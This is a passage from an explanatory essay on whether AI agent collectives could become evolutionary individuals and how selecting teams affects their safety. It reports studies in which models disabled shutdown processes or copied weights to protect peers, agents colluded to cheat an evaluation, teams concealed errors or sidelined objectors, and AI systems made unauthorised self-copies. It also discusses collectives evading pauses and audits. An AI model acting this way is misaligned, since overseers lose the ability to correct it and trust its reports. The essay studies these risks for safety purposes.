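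The project also lost an inherited trait and recovered it. The fourth team had recommended a method for part of the calculation, but only in its own report, not in the shared lessons. The next three teams ignored it. The supervisor then created a "Knowledge Integrator" to combine the earlier findings in one document, and made later teams read that document. A test of the neglected method soon succeeded. Copying every file does not guarantee heredity, because a team inherits only what its members read.

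This process has variation and heredity but hardly any selection. Cao and colleagues say it uses "no population and no crossover". The supervisor diagnoses a problem and designs a response, much as a manager reorganizes a department, rather than choosing among rival teams.

That approach is more common than breeding teams. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that population-based methods and tree search are the least used ways to evolve such systems. Cost is one likely reason. A full run of Weng and colleagues' method on the software faults cost about $13,000, and testing whole teams would mean paying for every member in every trial.

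Some searches use a population but discard it too early for anything to accumulate. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) describes a version of the program EvoAgent that combines and mutates agents' prompts but starts from scratch with every task. This version also scores candidates by how well their answers agree, so it can favour a widely shared mistake.

### How much does a team's structure matter?

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, studied teams of AI agents that revised themselves after each batch of tasks. The agents updated their prompts, skills or memories, and the team could add or remove roles and rewrite its rules. Some teams had no further structure, while others had rules for collaboration, conformity or competition, which determined what members shared and who decided on changes.

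Hwang and colleagues call these rules and the mix of members "social scaffolding", using the word as developmental psychologists do. They extend the method of *Evolve as a Team* (2026), which uses "scaffold" for the agent framework. Neither paper uses the term for an environment that makes groups reproduce.

The experiments covered 27 settings, which combined three mixes of weak and strong models, three ways of learning and three kinds of task. In 24 of them, the best of the three structures scored higher than evolution without one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if structure made no difference, the best of three scores would beat a fourth about three-quarters of the time, or in roughly 20 of the 27 settings. Individually, the structures beat no structure in 45 of 81 comparisons, tied in three and lost in 33. Hwang and colleagues also evolved each team only once per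 condition, so they could not measure how much outcomes varied between runs.

Some of the gains are large, however. On questions that required web research, one mixed team scored 74.2% with competition and 51.7% without any structure. A strong agent that evolved alone in the same way scored 49.2%.

In this case, members of the team competed with each other. The highest scorer became the chair, which receives the task and submits the answer. A strong agent replaced a weak one as chair and then did most of the work, with an average of only 1.4 members active per task. On questions about documents, the same rule promoted a weak agent, and the team did worse than without competition (15.1% against 21.5%).

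Even a team of identical models can select among its roles. In a test of understanding large programs, one team of strong agents with conformity rules dropped its developer and left all the work to its planner. The two had the same weights but different prompts and skills. The team scored 87.2%, compared with 76.8% for the same kind of team without a structure.

Whole teams compete at only one point in this system, when the current team and its revised version attempt the same 20 problems. The revision fails if it does clearly worse. For example, if the current team solves ten, the revision must solve at least nine. A revision that is just as good would fail about a quarter of the time by chance, so this check is a crude form of selection. It mostly removes harmful changes and does little to find better ones.

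### Selection by customers

A company that compares its own teams and copies the best one acts as a breeder. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) contrasts such human-controlled breeding with an "ecosystem" in which AI systems evolve without control. Markets lie somewhere between the two, because customers choose deliberately but no one decides which traits the whole market will favour. As with firms, a profitable system is not necessarily efficient.

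A market selects teams only if customers keep or drop each team as a unit. A business that pays for a finished piece of software does this, because it sees one product and one bill. A business that hires separate agents and replaces the weakest selects individuals, even if they work side by side. Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be used to test the difference between selecting teams and selecting individuals if each team had one balance and bankrupt teams were replaced by altered copies of profitable ones.

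In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which agents do affect one another. Three language models, instructed to be either collective or selfish, wrote strategies for games that set individual gain against the common good. Each of 512 simulated users had an agent with one of these strategies. After the agents played in random groups, users tended to copy the model and instructions of someone who had earned more. In the table, welfare runs from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

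| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sparing a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective users did better in small groups. Small random groups differ from one another more than large ones. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them, but a group of 64 almost never will.

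This can't be the whole explanation. The public goods game doubles contributions, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributing is a smaller loss in the small group, but still a loss. Because the groups form at random, players who always contribute meet the same partners, on average, as players who never do. The contributors would therefore earn less, however much the groups differed.

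The collective users may survive because their agents respond to one another. The strategies can depend on how many players cooperated in the previous round. One cooperator among four changes that number enough to keep others cooperating, but one among 64 hardly affects it. Reciprocity could therefore explain much of the result. Rerunning the simulation with strategies that ignore what the other players do could separate the two explanations.

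Teams in real markets can also die out for a reason that has little to do with their own performance. When a provider retires a model, every team built on it loses that model at the same time. What the teams have inherited outside the weights may survive the change. Weng and colleagues ran their best agent's code on several other GPT and Claude models, and it did better on each one than the code they had started from.

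## Could AI collectives come to sustain themselves as individuals?

Paul Rainey, whose laboratory ran the bacterial experiments, has also applied scaffolding to people and their AI systems. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a society could start a transition with one rule about inheritance. The arrangement has five steps:

1. The law requires everyone to have a personal AI device, which learns from its user.
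2. When people have a child, they copy the contents of their own device to a new one for the child.
3. Pairs of human and device now differ from one another, reproduce together and resemble their parent pairs. If some pairs leave more children than others, selection acts on the pair.
4. Selection favours pairs that work well together, so each partner comes to depend more on the other.
5. Eventually the pairs stay together without the law.

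The device doesn't need to be able to reproduce, because people do the copying. Rainey thinks inheritance from a single parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells.

Rainey sees almost no chance of the same outcome for human-only groups. A government could assign people to groups, forbid migration and split any group that met some target. But individuals would gain by breaking costly group norms, so the arrangement would need constant enforcement. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* also argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions, but not transitions in individuality.

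The experimental support for the human–AI proposal comes from bacteria. Rainey's colleagues grew red and green strains together in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to found the next 60. When they chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, both strains survived. Selection from outside can therefore keep two partners together. The idea that the partners would then evolve to stay together is a prediction based on the droplet model of community heredity.

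Human generations are also long. A type of pair that starts at 1% of the population and leaves 10% more children than the rest would take about 48 generations, or well over 1,000 years, to reach half the population. Devices could adapt to their users much faster, but through learning rather than selection between pairs. A company that sent the same update to every device could also erase the differences that families had passed on.

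Rainey considers the objection that people also inherit hammers, and replies that AI can learn and respond in real time. This explains why dependence might grow faster with AI, but not why inheriting a device would create a new individual when centuries of inheriting farms did not, even though inheriting a farm surely affected how many children survived.

### Three routes to a joint individual

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a version that needs no such law. They argue that as humans and AI come to depend on each other, AI could become a "core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's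 *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The Max Planck institute calls the idea speculative.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out the conditions more carefully. An *autogenic* transition is one in which a lineage produces a new component itself and later incorporates it into its own reproduction. The eukaryotic cell, by contrast, came from a merger of two separate microbes. Rainey distinguishes three routes:

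| Route | What must happen | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| AI that persists without reproducing | Human reproduction becomes tied to particular AI systems, and the human–AI pairs form lineages | Language models that developers repeatedly retrain and update |
| AI that reproduces independently | AI lineages vary and pass on traits, humans become reliably coupled to them, and something limits conflict between the partners | Experiments with self-copying and evolving agents |
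| AI that children inherit | A stable rule gives children an AI derived from their parents' | Some families pass on devices, settings and subscriptions |

In the first route, AI is the scaffold. If AI influences who finds a job or a partner, people who work well with it may have more children. But selection would still be changing humans, because the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Rainey says such systems remain largely outside full Darwinian individuality. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection doesn't always require offspring. But selection still requires several units that differ, and a single worldwide system would have nothing similar to compete with.

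Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is stating conditions, not predicting that anything will meet them.

If a transition did occur, the humans who started it might not control the result. One of the microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate.

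### Companies that copy themselves

Rainey also suggests that AI could let businesses reproduce. A firm's routines, knowledge and training methods are hard to copy while they exist mainly in employees' heads. If AI systems stored them, an owner could copy the systems to a new site and hire new people to work with the copies. Markets would then favour firms that produced successful copies of themselves.

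The cognitive scientist Thore Schönfeldt develops this proposal in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. The paper describes organisations in which humans and AI agents work as colleagues. The agents learn from the humans, and copies of the agents carry the organisation's structure and knowledge into its offspring. Organisations that acquire too few resources can't reproduce. Successful ones may develop a stronger division of labour, until their members depend on advantages they couldn't get elsewhere. These results come from theoretical analysis, not from observing such organisations, and Schönfeldt calls them preliminary.

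The proposal would solve the main problem with treating firms as Darwinian units, that firms seldom produce similar firms. But it is less clear that the humans would be part of the new individual. Each offspring firm hires its staff from the general population, and employees' children don't inherit their parents' jobs. The AI and the routines would carry nearly all the heredity. Although the humans could resign, their role would be more like that of the host cell that a virus uses to reproduce.

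### What would a collective of agents have to supply?

A collective of AI agents alone would not have to wait for human generations, but at present it relies on its developers for almost everything. Endogenization would mean that it took over these tasks:

| Support | What developers do now | What the collective would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Pay for models and machines | Earn enough to buy or rent them |
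| Copying | Start new teams from saved files | Set up a complete new team, with its roles and shared memory |
| Evaluation | Score results and choose which teams continue | Judge its own successors, or live or die by its income |
| Boundaries | Give teams separate workspaces and accounts | Control who joins and who can alter its members |
| The decision to stop | End runs and retire models | Recover from the loss of a machine or a model |

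Agents have made the most progress in earning money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that they can already hold cryptocurrency and use it to pay for the models they run on. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), some lineages survived while others died out, and descendants came to behave differently.

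But people still do much of the selecting. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that holders of a parent's tokens vote on the characteristics of its offspring, and that an agent "dies" if the market value of its tokens falls too low. In an earlier system, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), programs paid for their own copies by selling digital collectibles, so the programs buyers liked most left the most offspring. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technology for agents to fund their own copies already exists, but notes that they would depend on computing services that accept digital payments.

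Earning a profit is not enough for a lineage to last. Suppose a collective needs five months to save for one copy and has a 10% chance each month of closing for good. Its chance of surviving five months, q, is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it keeps saving and copying for as long as it survives, its expected number of copies is

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

which is about 1.4, so the lineage tends to grow. With a 20% monthly risk of closure, the expected number falls to 0.5 and the lineage dies out. A collective therefore needs a better than even chance of surviving long enough to pay for each copy.

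People are no longer the only ones who copy AI systems. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in which they made unauthorised copies on other machines. To reproduce a collective, though, agents would also have to copy the team's organisation, because copying only the agents would not create another team.

The evidence on self-evaluation is mixed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most systems that try to improve themselves without outside help soon level off. One of its examples is a method from 2023, so newer models may do better. A collective that had to cover its own costs wouldn't strictly need to evaluate itself, because its customers would do so, and failing collectives would run out of money.

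*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a division of labour closer to current practice. In the model, humans decide how much computing power each AI lineage gets, and so how fast it multiplies, while the AIs determine what their successors are like. Variation and heredity have become partly internal to the lineages, but fitness still depends on human choices.

Boundaries are harder to assess because most of the work concerns single agents. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built a very small neural network and derived all 416 of its weights from a secret key. A public blockchain checked the link at every step and rejected a substitute network, so the agent's identity no longer depended on trusting its operator. But the network never learned or reproduced, and its operator could still halt or seize it. During a 2.36-day run, it had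 to be resumed twice from the host machine.

*Swarm Contract* (2024) extends the idea to groups, proposing that only an agent itself, or a majority of cooperating agents, should be able to change the agent's internal logic. This rule would work somewhat like an immune system by preventing outsiders from simply replacing members, but it would also protect a harmful majority from correction.

Some agents run on sealed hardware that hides their keys even from the people who deployed them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that nobody involved can stop such an agent. This seems too strong, because sealed hardware still stops when its power is cut. To survive the loss of its host, an agent would need working copies elsewhere and some way to start them.

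No system described here combines all five abilities. Spore.fun's agents earn money and have offspring, but token holders influence the offspring's traits. Suzuki's agent has a firm identity but no income or descendants.

### What happens if the supports are removed?

For today's AI teams, the removal test for endogenization would probably give roughly these results:

| Support removed | What would probably last | What would probably be lost |
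|---|---|---|
| The training reward | Habits already stored in the weights | Further improvement through training |
| The orchestrating software | The models and their saved notes | Roles, message routes and shared memory, unless the agents rebuilt them |
| The developer's selection | The prompts and files of existing teams | The tendency of better teams to found more new ones |

Inherited traits can survive some changes in the systems that support them, as Weng and colleagues' agent code did when they moved it to other language models. But the researchers supplied those models and ran the tests, so the result shows that the code was portable but not that it could maintain itself.

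The removal test is also easier for software to pass than for cells. Cells that lose their patches keep mutating and competing, but if a developer stops rewarding an AI team and changes nothing else, the team's weights stay the same. A cooperative habit could last for years simply because nothing is changing it.

A fair test would let the agents keep changing. Researchers could allow them to edit their notes, recruit members and copy one another, then add a few agents that leave the work to their teammates. They could then compare teams that had gone through selection with teams that had not. If only the selected teams kept the added agents from spreading, that would be good evidence that those teams had an internal mechanism for doing so. Removing the orchestrating software as well would show whether the agents restored the division of labour or just carried on separately.

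### Cheap copies and central updates

One of the strongest objections to calling such a collective an individual is that its members are easy to copy. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* notes that once a transition is complete, the original units can replicate only as part of the whole. A developer can copy a good planning agent from a failing team into another team, so the agent's success need not depend on its team's. This might change if members became so specialised that they were useless elsewhere, much as ratchets make cells less likely to leave a group. But a developer could retrain such an agent, which nobody can do with a liver cell removed from the liver.

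Central control is probably an even more serious obstacle. Suppose that after years of competition, half of all teams run a cautious model and half a reckless one. If one provider supplies both models and replaces them with a third, the teams no longer differ in caution, and selection between them can no longer act on that trait, however strong it was before. Tides and patches cannot change every cell at once in this way. Retiring a model would also undermine the calculation about copies per lifetime, which assumes that collectives close independently.

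This objection is weaker when people run models on their own machines, because the original developer can't recall those copies. Müller and colleagues argue that with so many users copying and modifying agents, the situation looks more like ecology than breeding. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares these users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without any central plan. The farmers chose differently from one another, but humans still made the choices.

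Boudry seems right that having many breeders is different from having none. But decentralised breeding removes the central obstacle even if humans continue to select, because no single breeder could change every AI collective at once, just as no medieval farmer could change every field of wheat. Differences between collectives could then persist and build up.

Boudry accepts that collectives that reproduced without supervision would be a different matter, and he and the philosopher Simon Friederich say the same in *The Selfish Machine*. People would try to shut such collectives down, and if some survived, they would be those that were hardest to find or quickest to recover. The shutdowns would then select for the abilities that a self-sustaining collective needs.

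AI collectives may be able to become self-sustaining without going through a transition by natural selection. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems could inherit what their predecessors learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. A capable collective might therefore arrange its own income, backups and rules of membership within one generation, and it might never reproduce.

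In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess the whole agentic system rather than just the model, and to use measurable thresholds. One such measure would be how long a collective could keep running, repair itself and found new collectives after its developers withdrew. It would apply equally to evolved and designed abilities.

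## Would selecting AI collectives on purpose make them safer?

A developer with many AI teams can select among them as a poultry breeder selects among cages of hens, by keeping the groups apart, scoring them, copying the best and discarding the rest. Selecting whole cages produced hens that seldom killed their cagemates, but with AI teams the larger worry is harm to people outside the team.

### What selection between teams could do

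Suppose an agent raises its own score by 2 points by using computing time that its teammates need, which lowers their combined score by 3 points. A developer who copies the highest-scoring agents will spread this habit. Copying the highest-scoring teams instead will tend to remove it, because it leaves the agent's team a point worse off, and the developer doesn't need to know which agent is responsible.

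Selection of this kind also doesn't require agents that already cooperate. In the patch model, the timing of dispersal alone determined whether slow or fast growth evolved, so whoever controls the scaffold can strongly influence what spreads. For AI collectives, that is the developer, who controls the evaluation date, the budget, the rules for copying and the membership of every team.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about human groups choosing how to use AI. In its model, some people use AI as a substitute, letting it do most of the work, while others use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves.

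Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. If that person's skill is z, a learner's new skill comes from a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail (a Gumbel distribution), which peaks at z − α and has a spread of β. In a group of N people who all learn in the same way, the expected results are

average learner: z − α + 0.58β

best learner: z − α + β(ln N + 0.58)

AI reduces both the typical loss in copying, α, and the variety of results, β. In one comparison, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute halves both. The table applies these reductions to a group of 1,000 in which α is 5 and β is 1 without AI.

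| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best learner, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a substitute is best for the average learner, but the next generation learns from the most skilled learner, whose skill improves most with complementary use. In a mixed group, people who use AI as a substitute can also learn from someone who doesn't. Because people tend to copy the AI habits of those with more skill, substitution takes over when anyone can copy anyone.

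Group boundaries can help complementary AI use compete with substitution. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, one without AI and two with a few early adopters of either complementary use or substitution. In one run, people chose whose AI habits to copy from their own group 85% of the time, and complementary use spread to all three groups. In a wider set of simulations with different assumptions about AI's effects, people had to copy from their own group more than 90% of the time for this to happen. With weaker boundaries, complementary use sometimes rose by chance and then lost to substitution.

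Zhong and colleagues conclude that preserving organizational boundaries and a diversity of AI models would help with alignment in the long run. That conclusion goes well beyond their model, in which the AI never changes. Their model also leaves out the hardest problem in breeding AI teams, which is having to select on an imperfect measure of the quality we want. In the model, human skill itself determines what spreads.

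### Selecting on an imperfect score

A hen can't report a dead cage-mate as alive, but an AI team may be able to hide its failures. Suppose three of ten teams conceal their errors and score 1.2, while the honest teams score 1.0. If the developer copies teams in proportion to their scores, the share that conceal errors after n rounds is

0.3 × 1.2ⁿ / (0.3 × 1.2ⁿ + 0.7)

The share of teams that conceal errors is 34% after one round, 52% after five and 73% after ten. If the developer copies only the three highest-scoring teams, every team conceals errors after a single round. Breeders usually want stricter selection, but it makes a flawed score more dangerous.

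Audits can help. If they catch a fraction d of the concealing teams and score those teams zero, concealing teams average 1.2(1 − d), which falls below the honest teams' 1.0 once audits catch more than one in six. But audits also select for more skilful concealment. If they catch 40% of clumsy concealers and 5% of skilful ones, the clumsy teams average 0.72 and disappear, while the skilful ones average 1.14 and still outscore the honest teams.

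Selection can also change traits that nobody scored. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems would eventually meet the conditions for natural selection, but such warnings were mostly abstract until experiments like the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. In that market, charging agents for tokens also made them less accurate. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as high (0.78) when the experimenters replaced agents at random, so the link came from the language model rather than from selection. A developer could look for such links before selecting anything, although many will be harder to guess than the link between writing out the steps of a calculation and getting it right.

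### Cooperation with whom?

A team can cooperate perfectly and still serve people badly. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models this problem with AI farmers. Half grow hops and half grow barley, and each must trade with a farmer of the other kind to make beer. Each farmer then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in taking over vacant farms. A farmer that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that invests it all.

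Competition between groups doesn't favour AIs that share with humans. If one group of AI farmers shares half its beer with humans and another shares none, and each group trades only internally, the selfish group expands twice as fast. Chassang points out that sharing with humans, unlike the norms that cultural group selection favours, disadvantages the whole group of AI farmers as well as each member.

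In simulations with language models, farmers that shared with humans and traded with anyone soon lost out to selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer when farmers refused to trade with those that didn't share, but it still collapsed eventually. Also excluding anyone with weaker trading rules delayed the collapse further but made it steeper. The most durable farmers shared with humans and refused to trade with others only when enough farmers followed the same rule. The drawback is that these farmers give humans nothing when they are in the minority.

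Humans in this model control only the farmers' initial rules. A developer who breeds AI teams has more control, because they can refuse to copy any team that serves people badly. Deliberate selection is therefore safer than open competition in this respect, at least until collectives can pay for their own copies.

Competition may also favour harming rivals, as in models of parochial altruism. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents cooperated most reliably within their groups when they met repeatedly and their groups competed. Neither condition alone was consistently enough, which matches the simulations of human cooperation. But the agents could see the history of their interactions, so they may have been responding to incentives.

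Whether a team benefits from harming a rival depends partly on how many teams the developer compares. Suppose every team scores 1.0, and one gives up 0.1 to lower a single rival's score by 0.3. If the developer copies teams in proportion to their scores, a team with only one rival raises its share of the next generation from 50% to 56%. A team with nine rivals lowers its share from 10% to 9.4%, because most of the benefit goes to the other eight. Scoring each team against a fixed standard removes the incentive to harm rivals.

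Cohesive teams may also be harder to correct. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown, for example by disabling the shutdown process or copying model weights elsewhere. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they had information only about past interactions with the other model. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%. Selecting teams for cooperation might strengthen this tendency, though the experiments did not involve selection.

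Agents can also put a group's goal ahead of their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated, cooperated to cheat an evaluation, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Selecting only for self-sacrifice would favor this behavior. If selection made such loyalty part of the agents' weights or shared notes, the loyalty could persist after the developer stopped rewarding it.

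### Do teams behave worse than single agents?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents running the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for consulting proposals in areas where companies had broken the law. The other two asked for software, one program to recommend news and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. The newer Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings.

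| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (points out of 100) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 48.3 | 4.5 |
| News recommendations | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | 15.4 | 0.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps between teams and single agents about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but two GPT models showed no consistent gap. Refusals explain a little of the gap, because single agents more often declined to write a dubious proposal. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, about 78% of the gap in consulting remained. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

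In some consulting teams, agents that raised ethical concerns stopped receiving emails from their colleagues, which resembles selection within the team against members who objected. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. Changing the size, roles and structure of the consulting teams made little difference to the gap.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up with nine-agent teams and mostly newer Claude models. The two studies share tasks and several researchers, so this is not an independent replication. In the sepsis task, 28 of 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. That budget pays for only 14 treatments, enough for at most half the cases, so no program could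 meet both goals.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were not consistently better or worse, and a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

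Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

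Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, let it change any file, and give the whole team a written safety specification. This brought most teams close to the single-agent level, though an 8-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

These results weaken the case for group selection, because the teams had no selfish members to remove. The agents shared a goal and did their assigned parts, but often none took responsibility for the patients. Selecting such teams for low cost would favour those that miss more cases. Selecting them for cases caught might help, but appointing a safety lead is quicker and easier to check. Neither study selected whole teams or trained them on a shared reward, so the results only show how teams behave before group selection.

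A trait that makes a team less accurate can also protect it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member, even when they knew who the expert was, because they compromised instead of deferring. Compromising also made them more robust to adversarial input. Selecting teams for accuracy could favor deference and so make it easier for one persuasive but misaligned member to mislead the rest.

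Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put such members into four-player teams in a cooking game. Over 720 episodes, teams coped better when a single chat message identified both the culprit and what it was doing wrong. Noticing a problem was not enough, so general suspicion would be a poor trait to select for if it doesn't lead to messages like that.

### Would team scores catch collusion?

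A coalition inside a team might benefit its members at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on shared tasks such as scheduling meetings and dividing software work. The study gave two agents a private channel and measured whether the pair gained an advantage over their teammates, compared with a team that had only a public channel.

With a secret channel but no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence, because at least 11 increases would occur by chance about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. When the prompt also told the pair to maximize their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The channel also let the pair communicate more, so Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from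 that of extra discussion.

Unprompted coalitions had little effect on the team's result, so selecting teams by score would do little to remove them, even if the coalitions treated teammates unfairly. It would work better against coalitions that hurt performance on the shared task. Some agents planned to collude but didn't follow through, so a developer who scored teams only on their messages would also penalize harmless teams. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion directly.

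### Which design choices matter?

Biology is a better guide to some choices than to others:

| Choice | What the biological evidence predicts | How well this carries over to AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer scores | The scored trait changes, along with traits linked to it | Well, although teams may also learn to deceive the scorer |
| How isolated the teams are | Mixing makes groups alike and weakens selection between them | Partly, because teams often share a model |
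| When teams restart, and from how many members | Late restarts can favour restraint, and few founders limit cheats | Well for timing, less well for the number of founders |
| Whether selection can stop | Some group traits disappear without the scaffold and others persist | Poorly, because unused software doesn't evolve |

The score should include effects on people outside the team, since there is no selection pressure to preserve anything it leaves out. It would also help to have one audit that the developer never uses to choose teams. If the teams' scores rise while their results on that audit fall, selection may be favouring the wrong trait.

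Isolating teams from one another preserves useful differences between them and can contain bad habits. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how agents that see others benefit from breaking the rules may do the same, until rule-breaking becomes the group's norm. If the habit stays within one team, the developer can drop that team. But isolation also keeps teams from sharing warnings and good ideas, and if every copy of a model has the same flaw, isolation can't make teams differ in it.

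Small teams should strengthen selection between groups because they differ more from one another. Willis and colleagues found that cooperation survived better in smaller simulated groups, but selection between groups may not be the reason. Playing more games per generation averages out an agent's luck in being in a good group, which should weaken any such selection, yet the number of games barely changed their results.

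The timing of evaluation can matter as much for AI teams as the timing of dispersal does for cells. Suppose concealed errors are eventually discovered and lower a team's score by 0.5 points. Teams that conceal errors score 1.2 if the developer evaluates them early, but 0.7 if the developer waits. Over ten evaluations, their share rises from 30% to 73% if the evaluations are early, but falls to about 1% if they are late. Late evaluation is slower, however, and a developer may replace the underlying model before ten rounds are over.

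Because copies of one AI model already share their weights, a narrow bottleneck would mainly affect their notes and memories. Restarting a team from one member's notes could remove a bad habit that had spread among the others. But it could also lose what members in other roles had learned, much as a single cell can't found a community of several species. A developer can avoid this trade-off by restarting every role from a saved version that has passed an audit.

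Ending selection would stop a harmful trait from spreading but would not remove it, because AI teams stay the same unless something changes them. To remove it, the developer would also need to delete the affected teams and restore earlier versions, which may be impossible once other people have copies.

Selection could make AI teams harder to pause. If a team loses points whenever the developer pauses it, teams that resist or evade the pause will score higher. A developer could instead pause teams at random during evaluation, leave their scores unchanged, and exclude any team that interferes with the pause.
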